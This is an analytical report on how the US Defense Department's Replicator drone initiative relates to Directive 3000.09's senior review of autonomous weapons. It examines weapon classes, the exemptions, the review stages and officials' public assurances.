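# Whether Replicator systems fall under the Pentagon's autonomous weapon review (DoD Directive 3000.09)

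## What Replicator bought and what the directive governs

Replicator was a United States Department of Defense initiative to supply the military with thousands of cheap uncrewed aircraft, boats and other vehicles within two years. Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced it on August 28, 2023. DoD Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the department's policy on weapons that can find and attack targets with little or no further help from a person. Hicks had signed its 2023 version seven months before announcing Replicator.

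Officials said that Replicator's systems would follow the directive, but a system could do so without going through its senior review. In that review, three high officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some weapons from the review and does not cover unarmed drones at all. Which Replicator systems needed the review therefore depends on what the program bought and how the directive classifies weapons.

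### A plan to buy in numbers

*Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026) is the fullest account of Replicator. Hicks and Aaron Sherman, her speechwriter, both worked on the project, and they describe how a small group around her office planned it over the summer of 2023. They are good sources for dates and decisions, but they are judging their own work when they assess how well the project went, and both left the Pentagon in January 2025, seven months before the deadline.

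The goal was "multiple thousands in multiple domains" within 18 to 24 months, a domain being air, land, sea, undersea or space. The Congressional Research Service's briefing *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) gives August 2025 as the deadline. It also quotes Hicks on the reason, the Chinese military's advantage in mass: "more ships, more missiles, more forces." Planners wanted to spread combat power over many inexpensive machines, so that an enemy could not destroy much of it at once and would have to fire interceptors costing far more than the drones they hit. The model was Ukraine, which observers said was using as many as 10,000 cheap systems a month against Russia.

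The Pentagon calls such machines "attritable". The Congressional Research Service describes attritable systems as relatively low-cost ones that the department is more willing to risk losing. The term applies regardless of who or what chooses the target, so it can cover both a drone that a pilot steers all the way to impact and one that finds its own targets.

The military services nominated systems they already had in hand for Replicator and did the buying. The initiative created no new office or weapons program. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, coordinated the work, and Hicks and Admiral Christopher Grady, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, chaired a quarterly steering group. Hicks approved a first batch of systems in December 2023, and the department announced part of it the following May, a few weeks before the first deliveries.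 She approved a second batch in the summer of 2024, and the department gave some details in November. Replicator mostly sped up existing designs, so for many of its weapons the approval before fielding was probably the only one of the directive's two approvals that could still lie ahead.

The whole effort cost about $1 billion, Hicks and Sherman write, spread over two years in roughly equal parts.

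### The purchases with public names

The Congressional Research Service lists six systems by name and separates the selections that officials have confirmed from those it can only call reported.

| System | Maker | Type | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600 | AeroVironment | Loitering munition | Confirmed |
| Altius-600 | Anduril | Uncrewed aircraft | Confirmed |
| Ghost-X | Anduril | Uncrewed aircraft | Confirmed |
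| C-100 | Performance Drone Works | Uncrewed aircraft | Confirmed |
| Dive-LD | Anduril | Uncrewed undersea vehicle | Reported |
| DroneHunter F700 | Fortem Technologies | Counter-drone system | Reported |

Officials have also confirmed uncrewed surface vessels, more aircraft and counter-drone systems, but have not named the models. The DroneHunter seems to belong to "Replicator 2", which then-Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin started in September 2024 to defend bases against small drones.

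Of the six, the Switchblade 600 is the clearest example of a weapon. It is a loitering munition, an armed drone that can circle over an area while it searches or waits, and that destroys itself when it strikes its target. Unlike a missile whose target is fixed before launch, it stays in the air long enough for a person or a machine to choose the target after launch. The entries listed simply as aircraft are harder to classify, because such a drone may carry a camera or a warhead, and the model name in an announcement does not show which one a unit received.

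The department also chose seven companies to supply software for autonomy and for command and control, which made up much of the second batch. Hicks and Sherman describe software that would let a mixed fleet, operating in several domains, keep communicating and working together under attack. This suggests an interest in swarms, which are groups of drones that share data and divide tasks among themselves without an operator steering each one. The Congressional Research Service quotes an official who expected the software to let systems collaborate "to create lethal effects". According to the same briefing, swarming would likely need further advances in artificial intelligence or networking. The software purchases show an intention to develop swarms, but they are not evidence that any unit received an armed one.

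The department deliberately kept much of Replicator secret. Hicks's team wanted China to know the goal and the date but not the means. The department gave Congress a classified spending plan in February 2024 and finished a classification guide for the initiative that spring. The text of the 2024 defense appropriations acknowledged "more than $200,000,000" for Replicator. Hicks and Sherman say the true sum was larger, and that naming the budget lines would have revealed which kinds of drone the department was buying first. By November 2024 more than 30 companies held hardware or software awards, and the department had named only a fraction of them. Members of Congress complained that they too had trouble learning the details. Anyone trying to apply the directive from outside is therefore working from a sample of six names that the department picked.

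The best available estimate is that hundreds of systems arrived on time, where the plan was for thousands. The Congressional Research Service attributes this to one former defense official. Hicks and Sherman cite a former military official of the Defense Innovation Unit, who said that by the time he left in June 2025 "hundreds" had been delivered and "thousands more" were on contract. His count leaves out the last two months before the August deadline, when by his account systems were still being produced. He may well be the same official the Congressional Research Service cites, in which case the estimate rests on one person's memory. Hicks and Sherman say they do not know whether the department met the goal in August, and that it may have done so since. Pete Hegseth, who became Secretary of Defense in 2025, told Congress that year that Replicator had made "enormous strides toward" fielding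 multiple thousands, which does not mean it had fielded them.

Delivery is also different from fielding, which in the directive means making a weapon available for operational use, excluding testing, exercises and experiments. In December 2025 the commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, the main customer, called Replicator "very much alive" and said his command was exercising with it. Some of the hundreds of systems may therefore have been with soldiers but not yet fielded in the directive's sense.

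### What became of it

The Replicator name has faded since 2025, but the work has grown. In August 2025 Hegseth moved the counter-drone effort to a new body, Joint Interagency Task Force 401. A month later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the original effort had moved to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new division under Special Operations Command, partly because of delays. Hicks and Sherman estimate, from their reading of the budget lines, that the July 2025 spending law put between $4 billion and $8 billion into expanding the kinds of systems Replicator began with.

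On July 1, 2026 the department put its unmanned and autonomous systems under a single "direct reporting portfolio manager", who answers to the Deputy Secretary. The announcement, reprinted in Seapower Magazine's *Department of War Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), refers to faster development, buying and fielding. (The department has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025.) The one exception is a Navy program for uncrewed surface vessels, according to The Maritime Executive's *Pentagon Puts All Drone Programs Under One Office, Except Navy's MUSV*. Scanlon (2026) reported in *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* that the change took authority away from the services. This reversed one of Replicator's main design choices. Hicks had left the buying to the services, partly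 to keep the support of Senate appropriators and partly because she expected centralized reforms to end when their sponsors left.

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced a larger change that has not yet taken effect. The Autonomous Warfare Command would be a four-star headquarters meant to join the buying of drones to their use in operations. An interim team, Project Agincourt, is to spend a year preparing for it (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A November 30 memo that Vincent obtained calls for a nominee as commander by January 7, 2027 and initial operational capability by October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate the authorities he already has if Congress does not act. Hegseth is also seeking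 $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*), about fifty times what Replicator cost.

The directive still covers the drones after this reorganization, because it applies to the military departments, the combatant commands and every other organization in the Department of Defense. But the reorganization changes who submits weapons for review and who is responsible for them. The new portfolio manager reports to the Deputy Secretary, who can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

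### What the directive is

Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted it, calls the January 2023 reissue its first major update (Scharre 2023, *NOTEWORTHY*). The text grew from 15 pages to 24, with a flowchart and a working group to help officials through the procedure. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the update made a vague review process workable without adding major new limits on autonomous weapons. The 2023 version governed Replicator's purchases. The Pentagon did not order another revision until June 2026.

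The directive is internal policy, not a statute, and binds only the department's own people. The department can rewrite or replace it without a vote in Congress, though Congress requires notice of any change within 30 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that, contrary to a number of news reports, US policy does not prohibit the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. The directive requires every weapon it covers to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires testing, training and legal review, but it does not require a person to approve each shot.

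The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, from design to use in combat, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It excludes unarmed platforms, however autonomous, as well as cyber capabilities, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator guides by hand. Replicator could have included much more than weapons. Hicks had talked of floating or flying sensors, communications satellites, and ground vehicles to carry supplies. If unarmed, these would fall outside the directive and need no exemption from it.

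### The three classes of weapon

The directive sorts the remaining weapons by how their targets are selected. It defines target selection as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. Even a technically sophisticated weapon can fall in the least autonomous class if a person has chosen what it will hit.

A **semi-autonomous weapon system** is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. With the Javelin anti-tank missile, for example, a soldier locks the missile on to a particular tank and fires, and the missile then steers itself. The directive lets such a weapon find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones and decide when to fire, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage.

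The class also includes "lock-on-after-launch" munitions, whose seeker finds the target only in flight. The operator chooses a target beforehand, and the unit's tactics must make it as likely as possible that nothing else is in view when the seeker switches on. The probability that the weapon strikes the chosen target therefore depends on how people use it as well as on how engineers built it.

An **autonomous weapon system** is one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". The directive gives no example, but specialists often cite the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that searches an area for radar signals and dives on their source. The people who launch it choose the area and the kind of target, and the Harpy selects the particular radar. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2012 definition used the phrase "human operator" and that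 the new one omits "human". The change makes little difference because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

An **operator-supervised autonomous weapon system** is an autonomous weapon "designed to provide operators with the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon fails. For example, in its automatic mode, the Phalanx gun on US warships detects an incoming missile and shoots at it unless the crew stop it, because a person approving each burst would often be too slow.

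The directive counts a supervised weapon as a kind of autonomous weapon, although the common labels for the three classes, "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop", which the Congressional Research Service also uses, suggest that all three are separate. A stop button does not make a weapon semi-autonomous and can only help it qualify for certain exemptions from senior review, chiefly for defense against incoming attacks.

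Under the directive, a specific target group must be a discrete set of things, such as a particular flotilla or formation of tanks. A type of target, even a single model of tank, does not count. An operator who sends a drone to hit any tank of a given model in a valley has therefore not selected a target group, and a drone that can carry out that order selects its own targets. The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it *can* do, but a semi-autonomous weapon as one *intended* to engage only what an operator has selected. A drone that has the software to find its own targets, but that its owners intend to use only against targets they have picked, fits parts of both definitions.

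Public descriptions of Replicator use the terms "loitering munition", "swarm" and "attritable", none of which appears in the directive. These terms describe how a drone flies, how it works with other drones and how little it costs, so they don't determine its class under the directive. The class of the Switchblade 600, or of any aircraft running the new collaborative software, depends mainly on who picks the target and whether the weapon has any mode in which it may pick one itself.

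## How a weapon is sent to senior review or exempted from it

Paragraph 1.2.c of the directive generally requires senior review of autonomous weapons, including those that also have a semi-autonomous mode. Without a waiver for urgent military need, a Replicator drone can avoid the review only if it is not a weapon, fits one of the four exemptions in paragraph 1.2.d, or is already covered by an earlier department approval.

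Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, compared the 2023 directive with the earlier text paragraph by paragraph and found the essence of the process "largely unchanged". But two changes matter a good deal for Replicator. The new text exempts more kinds of defensive weapon, and it makes clear that a weapon with an autonomous mode is not exempt from review just because it also has a semi-autonomous one.

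### Drones that carry no weapon

Paragraph 1.1.b excludes unarmed platforms, so however clever a drone's software, the directive does not apply until the drone carries a weapon.

At least two of the named Replicator purchases, the Ghost-X and the C-100, probably fall under the exclusion for unarmed systems. The Department of Defense's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Announces Additional Replicator All-Domain Attritable Autonomous Capabilities* (2024) describes them as small aircraft for Army companies, with reconnaissance, surveillance and target acquisition missions. But it also describes their payloads as modular and quick to reconfigure. If a company swaps the camera for an explosive charge, the aircraft becomes a weapon and the exclusion no longer applies. Human Rights Watch recalls a similar concern, that early armed drones escaped proper review because they had first entered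 service as unarmed surveillance aircraft, and says the 2023 rules on modified systems may address it.

"Target acquisition" raises a different problem. If an unarmed drone finds a tank and sends the tank's position to a missile crew, the directive covers the missile but not the drone. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) warns that autonomy may come to exist more in a network of connected platforms than in any single weapon, which would strain rules that assess weapons individually.

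### The four exemptions

An armed system needs no senior review if the department intends to use it in one of four ways.

| Paragraph | What it exempts | Operator's part | Possible Replicator example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2.d.(1) | Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode intended to work autonomously | Selects the targets | Loitering munition that strikes only what its operator picks |
| 1.2.d.(2) | Weapons defending staffed installations or crewed platforms against time-critical or saturation attacks | Supervises and can stop an engagement | Counter-drone interceptor at an air base |
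| 1.2.d.(3) | Weapons defending deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Supervises and can stop an engagement | Gun on an uncrewed boat |
| 1.2.d.(4) | Weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force | None required | Jammer that disables enemy drones |

The last three exemptions cover only weapons that attack "materiel", meaning equipment rather than people. An autonomous weapon meant to select people as targets therefore fits none of the exemptions and needs the senior review unless the Deputy Secretary waives it. The directive does not forbid such a weapon, and Human Rights Watch objects that the department may build one if the three officials agree.

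Austin wanted Replicator's second phase, the counter-drone effort, to deliver "meaningfully improved" protection of critical assets within two years of Congress approving the money, according to The Hill's *Pentagon announces Replicator 2 initiative as US eyes more AI weapon capabilities*. The department announced the phase's first purchase on January 11, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. Suppose dozens of explosive drones fly at an air base, and an interceptor selects and destroys them while a soldier watches and can call it off. This closely fits the exemption in paragraph 1.2.d.(2) because the targets are objects, the defense is local, people work at the base, and the attack leaves no time to approve each shot.

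The exemption fits some other situations less well. Much of the current alarm is about drones that fly over bases without permission, perhaps to take pictures. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports a recent surge in such flights and fears of foreign surveillance. Taking photographs is not obviously an "attempted" attack, so an interceptor that selected and engaged these drones by itself may well not qualify. (If an operator chose which drone to bring down, the interceptor would be working semi-autonomously and could qualify under 1.2.d.(1) instead.) An unstaffed radar site is not an installation "with personnel", and an infantry platoon on the move does not seem to be either an installation or a platform with people on board. The same interceptor could therefore be exempt at one post and need review at another, which is awkward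 for a department that buys one model for many places.

The 2023 text loosened one condition for exemption. Scharre explains that under the 2012 version, a supervised weapon had to be in the same place as people, who could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The exemption now also covers "networked defense", in which a person supervises the weapon over a data link and the weapon can be some distance from the base it protects.

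**Weapons on uncrewed vessels.** Officials have not described any weapons on Replicator's uncrewed surface vessels. If such a boat carried a gun to shoot down incoming drones, paragraph 1.2.d.(3) would probably exempt the gun, as long as an operator could intervene. Under this new exemption, Scharre writes, the department could, for example, place the Navy's Aegis air defense system on an uncrewed vessel without special approval. He also notes that, unlike the exemption for bases and crewed platforms, this one is not limited to local defense against time-critical or saturation attacks.

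Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, thinks this exemption could cover many weapons. "The word 'defending' is doing a ton of work," he told Breaking Defense. His example is a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon to protect itself. If it wandered near an enemy tank formation, it could fight as long as it did not target humans, though tanks usually have humans inside. This is a broad reading of the text, but the text allows it. An explosive boat sent out to sink a warship is not defending anything, so no reasonable reading of 1.2.d.(3) would exempt it. But the paragraph does not limit how far away the defense can take place or require the enemy to have attacked first. For a vehicle deep in hostile territory, almost any nearby equipment could count as a threat.

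Only paragraph 1.2.d.(4) exempts an autonomous weapon from senior review even if no operator supervises it, presumably because the harm is limited. Electronic jamming of enemy drones would qualify. An interceptor that rams its target or throws a net over it applies physical force, so to be exempt it would most likely have to qualify as a supervised defensive weapon or a semi-autonomous one.

### Earlier approvals, and who makes the determination

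Under paragraph 4.1, a weapon covered by a previous approval does not need a new review. Few Replicator systems are likely to have used this route, because there may have been no previous approvals to rely on. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Human Rights Watch reports that an official who was asked again at a briefing for civil society groups on January 30, 2023, declined to comment on individual weapons. The Pentagon could have approved a weapon since the 2019 statement. Without a previous approval that covers it, a Replicator weapon has to be exempt, receive a waiver or go through the review.

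In practice, the organization buying a weapon first decides whether it needs senior review, because paragraph 2.9.e requires the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies to submit any weapon that does. If they conclude that a weapon does not need review, they are supposed to record that conclusion before formal development and again before fielding, whatever buying procedure they use. Paragraph 2.2.b directs the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment to put this requirement into the department's buying rules.

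Scharre considers this a real improvement because someone now has to ask whether a weapon needs review. Under the 2012 text, he writes, there was "no box to check in the acquisition process", and a weapon could go through the whole process without anyone asking. The record is internal, however, and the directive does not require the department to publish it or send it to Congress.

A buyer unsure whether a weapon needs review can get advice from the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which the 2023 text created. The group also supports the three officials when they conduct a review. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy appoints its chair. Its other members represent the under secretaries for buying and for research, the General Counsel, the chief digital and AI officer, the head of operational testing and several parts of the Joint Staff. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director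 of emerging capabilities policy, told Breaking Defense that the group would "put the paper package together" and that senior leaders would still make the decision.

The group advises on classification "when requested", so a service that is confident its drone is semi-autonomous can record that conclusion and proceed without consulting it. The Under Secretary for Policy has general oversight of autonomous weapons and could presumably step in, but no paragraph of the directive requires anyone outside the buying organization to check each exemption. Human Rights Watch, drawing on a comment by Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, asked for more clarity about who determines when a review is necessary. The official at the January 2023 briefing described an informal process in which people in the department are "constantly having conversations" about how particular weapons fall under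 the directive.

### The two approvals

Three officials must approve a weapon at each of the two stages of senior review, and two of them are the same at both stages. Paragraphs 4.1.c and 4.1.d list what the officials must verify.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
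| Human judgment | The design makes it possible | Demonstrations have shown that the system, doctrine and training allow it |
| Time and area | The weapon will finish an engagement within intended limits, or else stop or consult an operator | No separate item |
| Risks to non-targets | The design and the plan for using it account for them | No separate item |
| Failure and tampering | The design minimizes both the chance and the consequences | Protections are in place, with monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
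| Testing | Plans exist | Tests have assessed performance under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
| Training and controls | No separate item | Training is available and in use, and operators can understand the controls and switch functions on and off |
| AI | Plans exist to follow the department's AI ethics principles | Use will follow those principles |
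| Law | Preliminary legal review complete | Legal review complete |

Officials judge mostly drawings and plans when deciding whether to approve development, then judge the finished weapon and the people trained to use it when deciding whether to approve fielding. If they refuse, the instruction in the directive's flow chart is "Do not develop or field the system."

The approval before development may never have applied to Replicator's existing designs, because of how the directive defines development and fielding. The 2012 text defined neither "formal development" nor "fielding". In the 2023 version, formal development of a major program starts at Milestone B, when the department commits to engineering a weapon for production. For smaller programs, it starts after the preliminary design review that ends the technology maturation phase. Laboratory work and early experiments come before either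 point, and Horowitz confirmed that the directive's reviews do not cover them. A company that designs a drone with its own money and then offers it for sale has done the equivalent work outside the department's process.

Paragraph 4.1 supports this reading, since it requires both approvals for a weapon "to be developed and then fielded by DoD". Paragraph 1.2.c contains no such condition, so a strict reader could insist on both approvals every time, though an official can hardly approve the start of development for something already in production. If the department paid to add autonomous targeting to a finished drone, however, that work might itself count as formal development.

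The fielding approval is much harder to skip, because the definition of fielding applies "regardless of the acquisition approach" and explicitly includes prototyping efforts. A commercial product bought quickly still counts as fielded once soldiers can take it into combat.

Replicator's November 2024 announcement included systems at different stages. The Air Force's Enterprise Test Vehicle was still in development, with four companies supplying prototypes and the service planning to spend a year on design variants. An armed and autonomous version could have needed both approvals, one before formal development and one before fielding. The Altius-600, which the announcement lists as a loitering munition, was going to the Marine Corps for "fielding and expanded experimentation". Under the directive, Marines could experiment with the munition without a fielding approval, but to make it available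 for operations they would need that approval, an exemption or a waiver.

A weapon that goes only through the fielding approval also misses two of the checks. Paragraph 1.2.a applies the limits on time and area to every weapon, so testers should examine them anyway. The check on risks to non-targets has no exact counterpart among the fielding criteria, although the legal review must cover the law of war, which protects civilians. Scharre calls this check an important addition, because much of the concern about autonomous weapons is that they will attack something other than the intended target. Three senior officials might approve the use of an off-the-shelf drone without the directive requiring them to check specifically for risks to non-targets.

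### What an exempt weapon must still satisfy

Exemption from senior review is often confused with exemption from the directive. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes the senior review as a requirement for covered autonomous "and semi-autonomous" systems, but paragraph 1.2.d.(1) exempts weapons that are only semi-autonomous. A Department of Defense news story correctly reports that all weapons go through extensive testing and review, and that the directive requires "something more" for autonomous weapons without an exemption.

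A Replicator munition that strikes only targets its operator has picked would need no signature from the three officials, but the service buying it would still have to design it to allow appropriate human judgment. The service must test the hardware and software under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, certify that operators have been trained, and give them controls they can readily understand. Under paragraph 2.9.c, it must also conduct a legal review of the purchase, covering domestic and international law.

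The testing rules apply whichever buying procedure a service uses. Scharre notes that some of those procedures involve little oversight from the Secretary of Defense's office, so this clause keeps a hurried program from using them to avoid the rules. But he finds the standard itself weaker than before. In 2012, testing had to "ensure" that weapons would work as expected, and since 2023 it has had to "provide sufficient confidence" that they will. Human Rights Watch makes the same criticism.

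Exempt weapons get no senior review, so they depend most on the strength of these ordinary reviews. Reviewers of counter-drone weapons are now under pressure to move quickly. In a memo signed on September 28, 2026, Hegseth told review authorities to treat delays as operational risks, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*. The memo also made Joint Interagency Task Force 401 a shared repository of technical data and hazard assessments for weapon safety reviews. A corrected version dated November 5 told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force.

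Both changes leave the reviews in place. Shared hazard assessments might even improve them, since each service would no longer start from nothing, and under the corrected memo completed legal reviews still go to the General Counsel's office. But reviewers must now account for a refusal in a way they don't have to for an approval. An interceptor exempt from senior review under 1.2.d.(2) would be checked only by these reviewers.

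### The word "intended"

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is probably the most important one for Replicator's munitions, but its scope is uncertain. For example, a drone might have two modes. In the first, it shows its operator possible targets and attacks only the one the operator picks. In the second, it searches a valley for a given model of tank and attacks any it finds. If the service that buys the drone switches the search mode off in the settings and orders its units never to turn it on, it is unclear whether the exemption applies.

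Paragraph 1.2.d.(1) exempts a semi-autonomous weapon only if it has no "modes of operation in which they are intended to function" autonomously. The natural way to apply this is to look at each mode and ask what it is for. Engineers built the search mode so that the drone would choose its own targets, and an order not to use the mode does not change its purpose. On this reading the drone needs senior review. Scharre takes the same view, writing that "if a weapon has an autonomous mode, it must be reviewed". (As a general rule that goes a little too far. The Patriot and Aegis air defense systems, his own examples, have autonomous modes that could still qualify for the exemptions for supervised defense.)

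Under the flow chart in Figure 1 of the directive, however, the drone proceeds without senior review. The chart exempts a weapon that is "only intended to be used as a semi-autonomous weapon system", and the service intends to use only the mode in which an operator picks the target.

The chart should not override the exemption paragraph it summarizes, since paragraph 4.3 says only that the chart "can help determine" whether a weapon needs review. But the exemption paragraph is itself unclear. It exempts weapons "intended to be used" in certain ways, which is a test of plans rather than equipment. A lawyer for the service could argue that if nobody plans to run the search mode, the drone has no mode in which anyone intends it to function autonomously. That reading would make the paragraph agree with the chart. Paragraph 1.2.c would still have some effect, because weapons whose owners planned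 to use both modes would still go to review.

The stricter reading is slightly better. It gives the word "modes" its ordinary meaning, and an inspector can check whether a mode exists, while a plan for using it can change overnight. The looser reading has a practical argument in its favor, because commercial software often includes features that a customer never uses. Sending every drone with such features to three of the Pentagon's most senior officials would be slow for a program meant to buy thousands.

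This problem arises with at least one Replicator purchase. Just Security argues that Anduril's Altius drones, including the 600, could plausibly count as autonomous weapons, because they can recognize and track targets by themselves and the company has advertised them with an operator "on the loop". In practice, according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator must make the final decision to attack. Just Security concludes that "system design and standard operating procedure" together keep the Altius semi-autonomous. If the design of the version that the military bought prevents it from attacking without an operator's decision, it has no autonomous mode and is exempt on any reading. If only the operating procedure prevents such an attack, the drone is in the same position as the imaginary one above.

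Under the looser reading, some senior review would remain. Paragraph 2.12.c requires combatant commanders to ensure that nobody uses a weapon outside the terms of its exemption without specific approval, so a commander who wanted to use the search mode would have to request that approval. But the request would probably come in a crisis, when the unit already had the drones and there was little time to examine how they choose targets.

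### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" for every weapon it covers, including those exempt from senior review. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, writing jointly, object that neither the 2012 text nor the 2023 text makes clear what level is appropriate or who will decide. They prefer "meaningful human control", a phrase common in treaty talks, because "control" covers both judgment and the physical act of restraining a weapon.

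The department left the phrase open on purpose. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a US government paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, argues that "there is not a fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment". The right level can vary with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even the function within a single weapon. For example, a Phalanx gun can hit an incoming missile faster and more accurately than a human gunner could, so less human involvement may be better there. The paper adds that an operator can have less control over a weapon and still make better judgments, because automating routine tasks may leave more time to understand the wider situation.

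This is a good reason not to write one number or one procedure into the directive, but it does little to answer the question of who decides. For a weapon that goes to senior review, the directive requires three named officials to verify at each stage that the weapon allows appropriate judgment, so Human Rights Watch's complaint is weaker there than it appears. The complaint is stronger for an exempt weapon, because the service that designs or buys the weapon also judges whether the level of human judgment is appropriate and certifies that its own operators can exercise it.

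The 2023 definition of an "unintended engagement" still includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", as the old one did. This weakens the organization's argument that the new definition covers only force aimed at the wrong target and no longer covers unintended harm, such as damage to civilian infrastructure. An official at the January briefing said the aim had been to broaden the term.

The hardest case for the department is in the 2018 paper, which came from its own side. The paper describes an operator who has full control of a weapon but only presses a button "reflexively" to approve each strike that the weapon recommends. According to the paper, such an operator exercises little judgment, if any. If that weapon were a Replicator drone, it could still qualify as semi-autonomous because an operator had selected every target. It would then need no senior review, and the service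 that bought it would decide whether so little judgment was appropriate.

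## What officials said about Replicator and what can be verified

When a service decides that its drone is exempt from senior review, the record stays inside the Pentagon, so outsiders have had to rely on officials' public statements about Replicator. From August 2023 to February 2024, officials gave several assurances that the initiative would use autonomy responsibly, but they did not say whether any of its weapons needed the review.

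### Hicks's speeches of August and September 2023

When Hicks announced Replicator on August 28, 2023, she said the department would develop the systems in line with its ethical and responsible approach to AI and autonomy, according to a summary in ExecutiveGov's *Kathleen Hicks*. That approach presumably includes the directive, the department's AI ethics principles and much else. As summarized, her promise covered both armed and unarmed systems but included no procedure that anyone could later check.

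Hicks gave a second speech on September 6 to explain the initiative. According to The Hill's *Pentagon's new AI drone initiative seeks 'game-changing shift' to global defense*, she called the policy on autonomy in weapons "clear and well-established" and said, "There is always a human responsible for the use of force, full stop."

Hicks's sentence is less strict than it sounds. It is true of all three classes of weapon in the directive, including autonomous weapons that need senior review, because a person can be responsible for an attack without having chosen the target. For example, a commander who launches a Harpy, a loitering munition that finds and selects radars by itself, is responsible for what it destroys.

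In the same speech, Hicks said that all-domain attritable autonomous systems ("ADA2") and weapons were "not synonymous", because such systems had many uses other than attack (quoted in an open letter by the advocacy group Public Citizen, 2024). This committed the department to very little, since it would be true whether one in ten Replicator systems was unarmed or nine in ten. Hicks did not say whether the armed systems would select their own targets, which is what matters for the review.

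Some press reports blurred this distinction. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* presents the remark as a distinction between Replicator systems and *autonomous* weapon systems, which would be a stronger assurance than the one in the quotation. The Hill made the opposite error, reporting that Hicks said "autonomous weapons" could help a defender stop a larger aggressor, where the Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023) has only "these capabilities". The department's account, which does not mention the directive, focuses on sensors, supplies and scouting. But it also has Hicks imagining flocks of aircraft "building on what we've seen in Ukraine", where many of the drones are weapons.

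Hicks also cited the military's experience, saying it had put autonomy into weapons "for decades" and giving Aegis destroyers and Phalanx guns as examples. Both are defensive systems with a crew who can stop them, so they closely fit the exemption for supervised defense. Their long use is some evidence that US forces can handle autonomy safely, but it gives almost no indication of how the department would judge a drone sent to look for targets over enemy territory, which would need the senior review.

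### The Defense Innovation Unit's account in February 2024

The most specific assurance came from Aditi Kumar, a deputy director of the Defense Innovation Unit, at the unit's summit in California in February 2024, two months after Hicks approved the first batch of systems. Kumar said her team was working closely with the Pentagon's policy office on how to apply the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *DIU consults Pentagon policy shop to move Replicator technology at 'responsible speed'*. The aim was to develop, field and scale Replicator's weapons with "responsible speed".

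Kumar's account is easier to test than Hicks's because she named both the directive and the office that oversees it, but her promise was conditional. "If DOD Directive 3000.09 kicks in and applies", she said, the unit would bring in the policy office and "accelerate that review process". Strictly, the directive applies to every weapon Replicator bought, including those that strike only targets an operator has picked, so Kumar seems to have been using its number as shorthand for the senior review. On that reading, she meant that some weapons might need the review and that her team was ready for it, without saying that any did.

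She also explained why the answer might not be settled yet. Indo-Pacific Command was still refining its plans for using the drones, and those plans might "presume a level of autonomy that we need to build". The unit was building that software while the services bought the aircraft and boats. A drone could therefore have been semi-autonomous when Hicks selected it and gained an autonomous mode later.

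The directive sets no minimum time for reviews, so the promise to speed them up is not improper. But the people who wanted Replicator to move fast also held key positions under the directive. Admiral Grady, who chaired the steering group with Hicks, held an office that made him one of the three officials who would have to approve any reviewed weapon. Hicks could waive the review. Hicks and Sherman recount that Horowitz, whose office dealt with policy on emerging capabilities, had advised on Replicator's feasibility before its launch, and they describe him as a long-standing advocate of fielding large numbers of cheap, precise weapons. These roles make it unlikely that Replicator's leaders overlooked the directive, but they also mean that the review, if it took place, was not much of an outside check.

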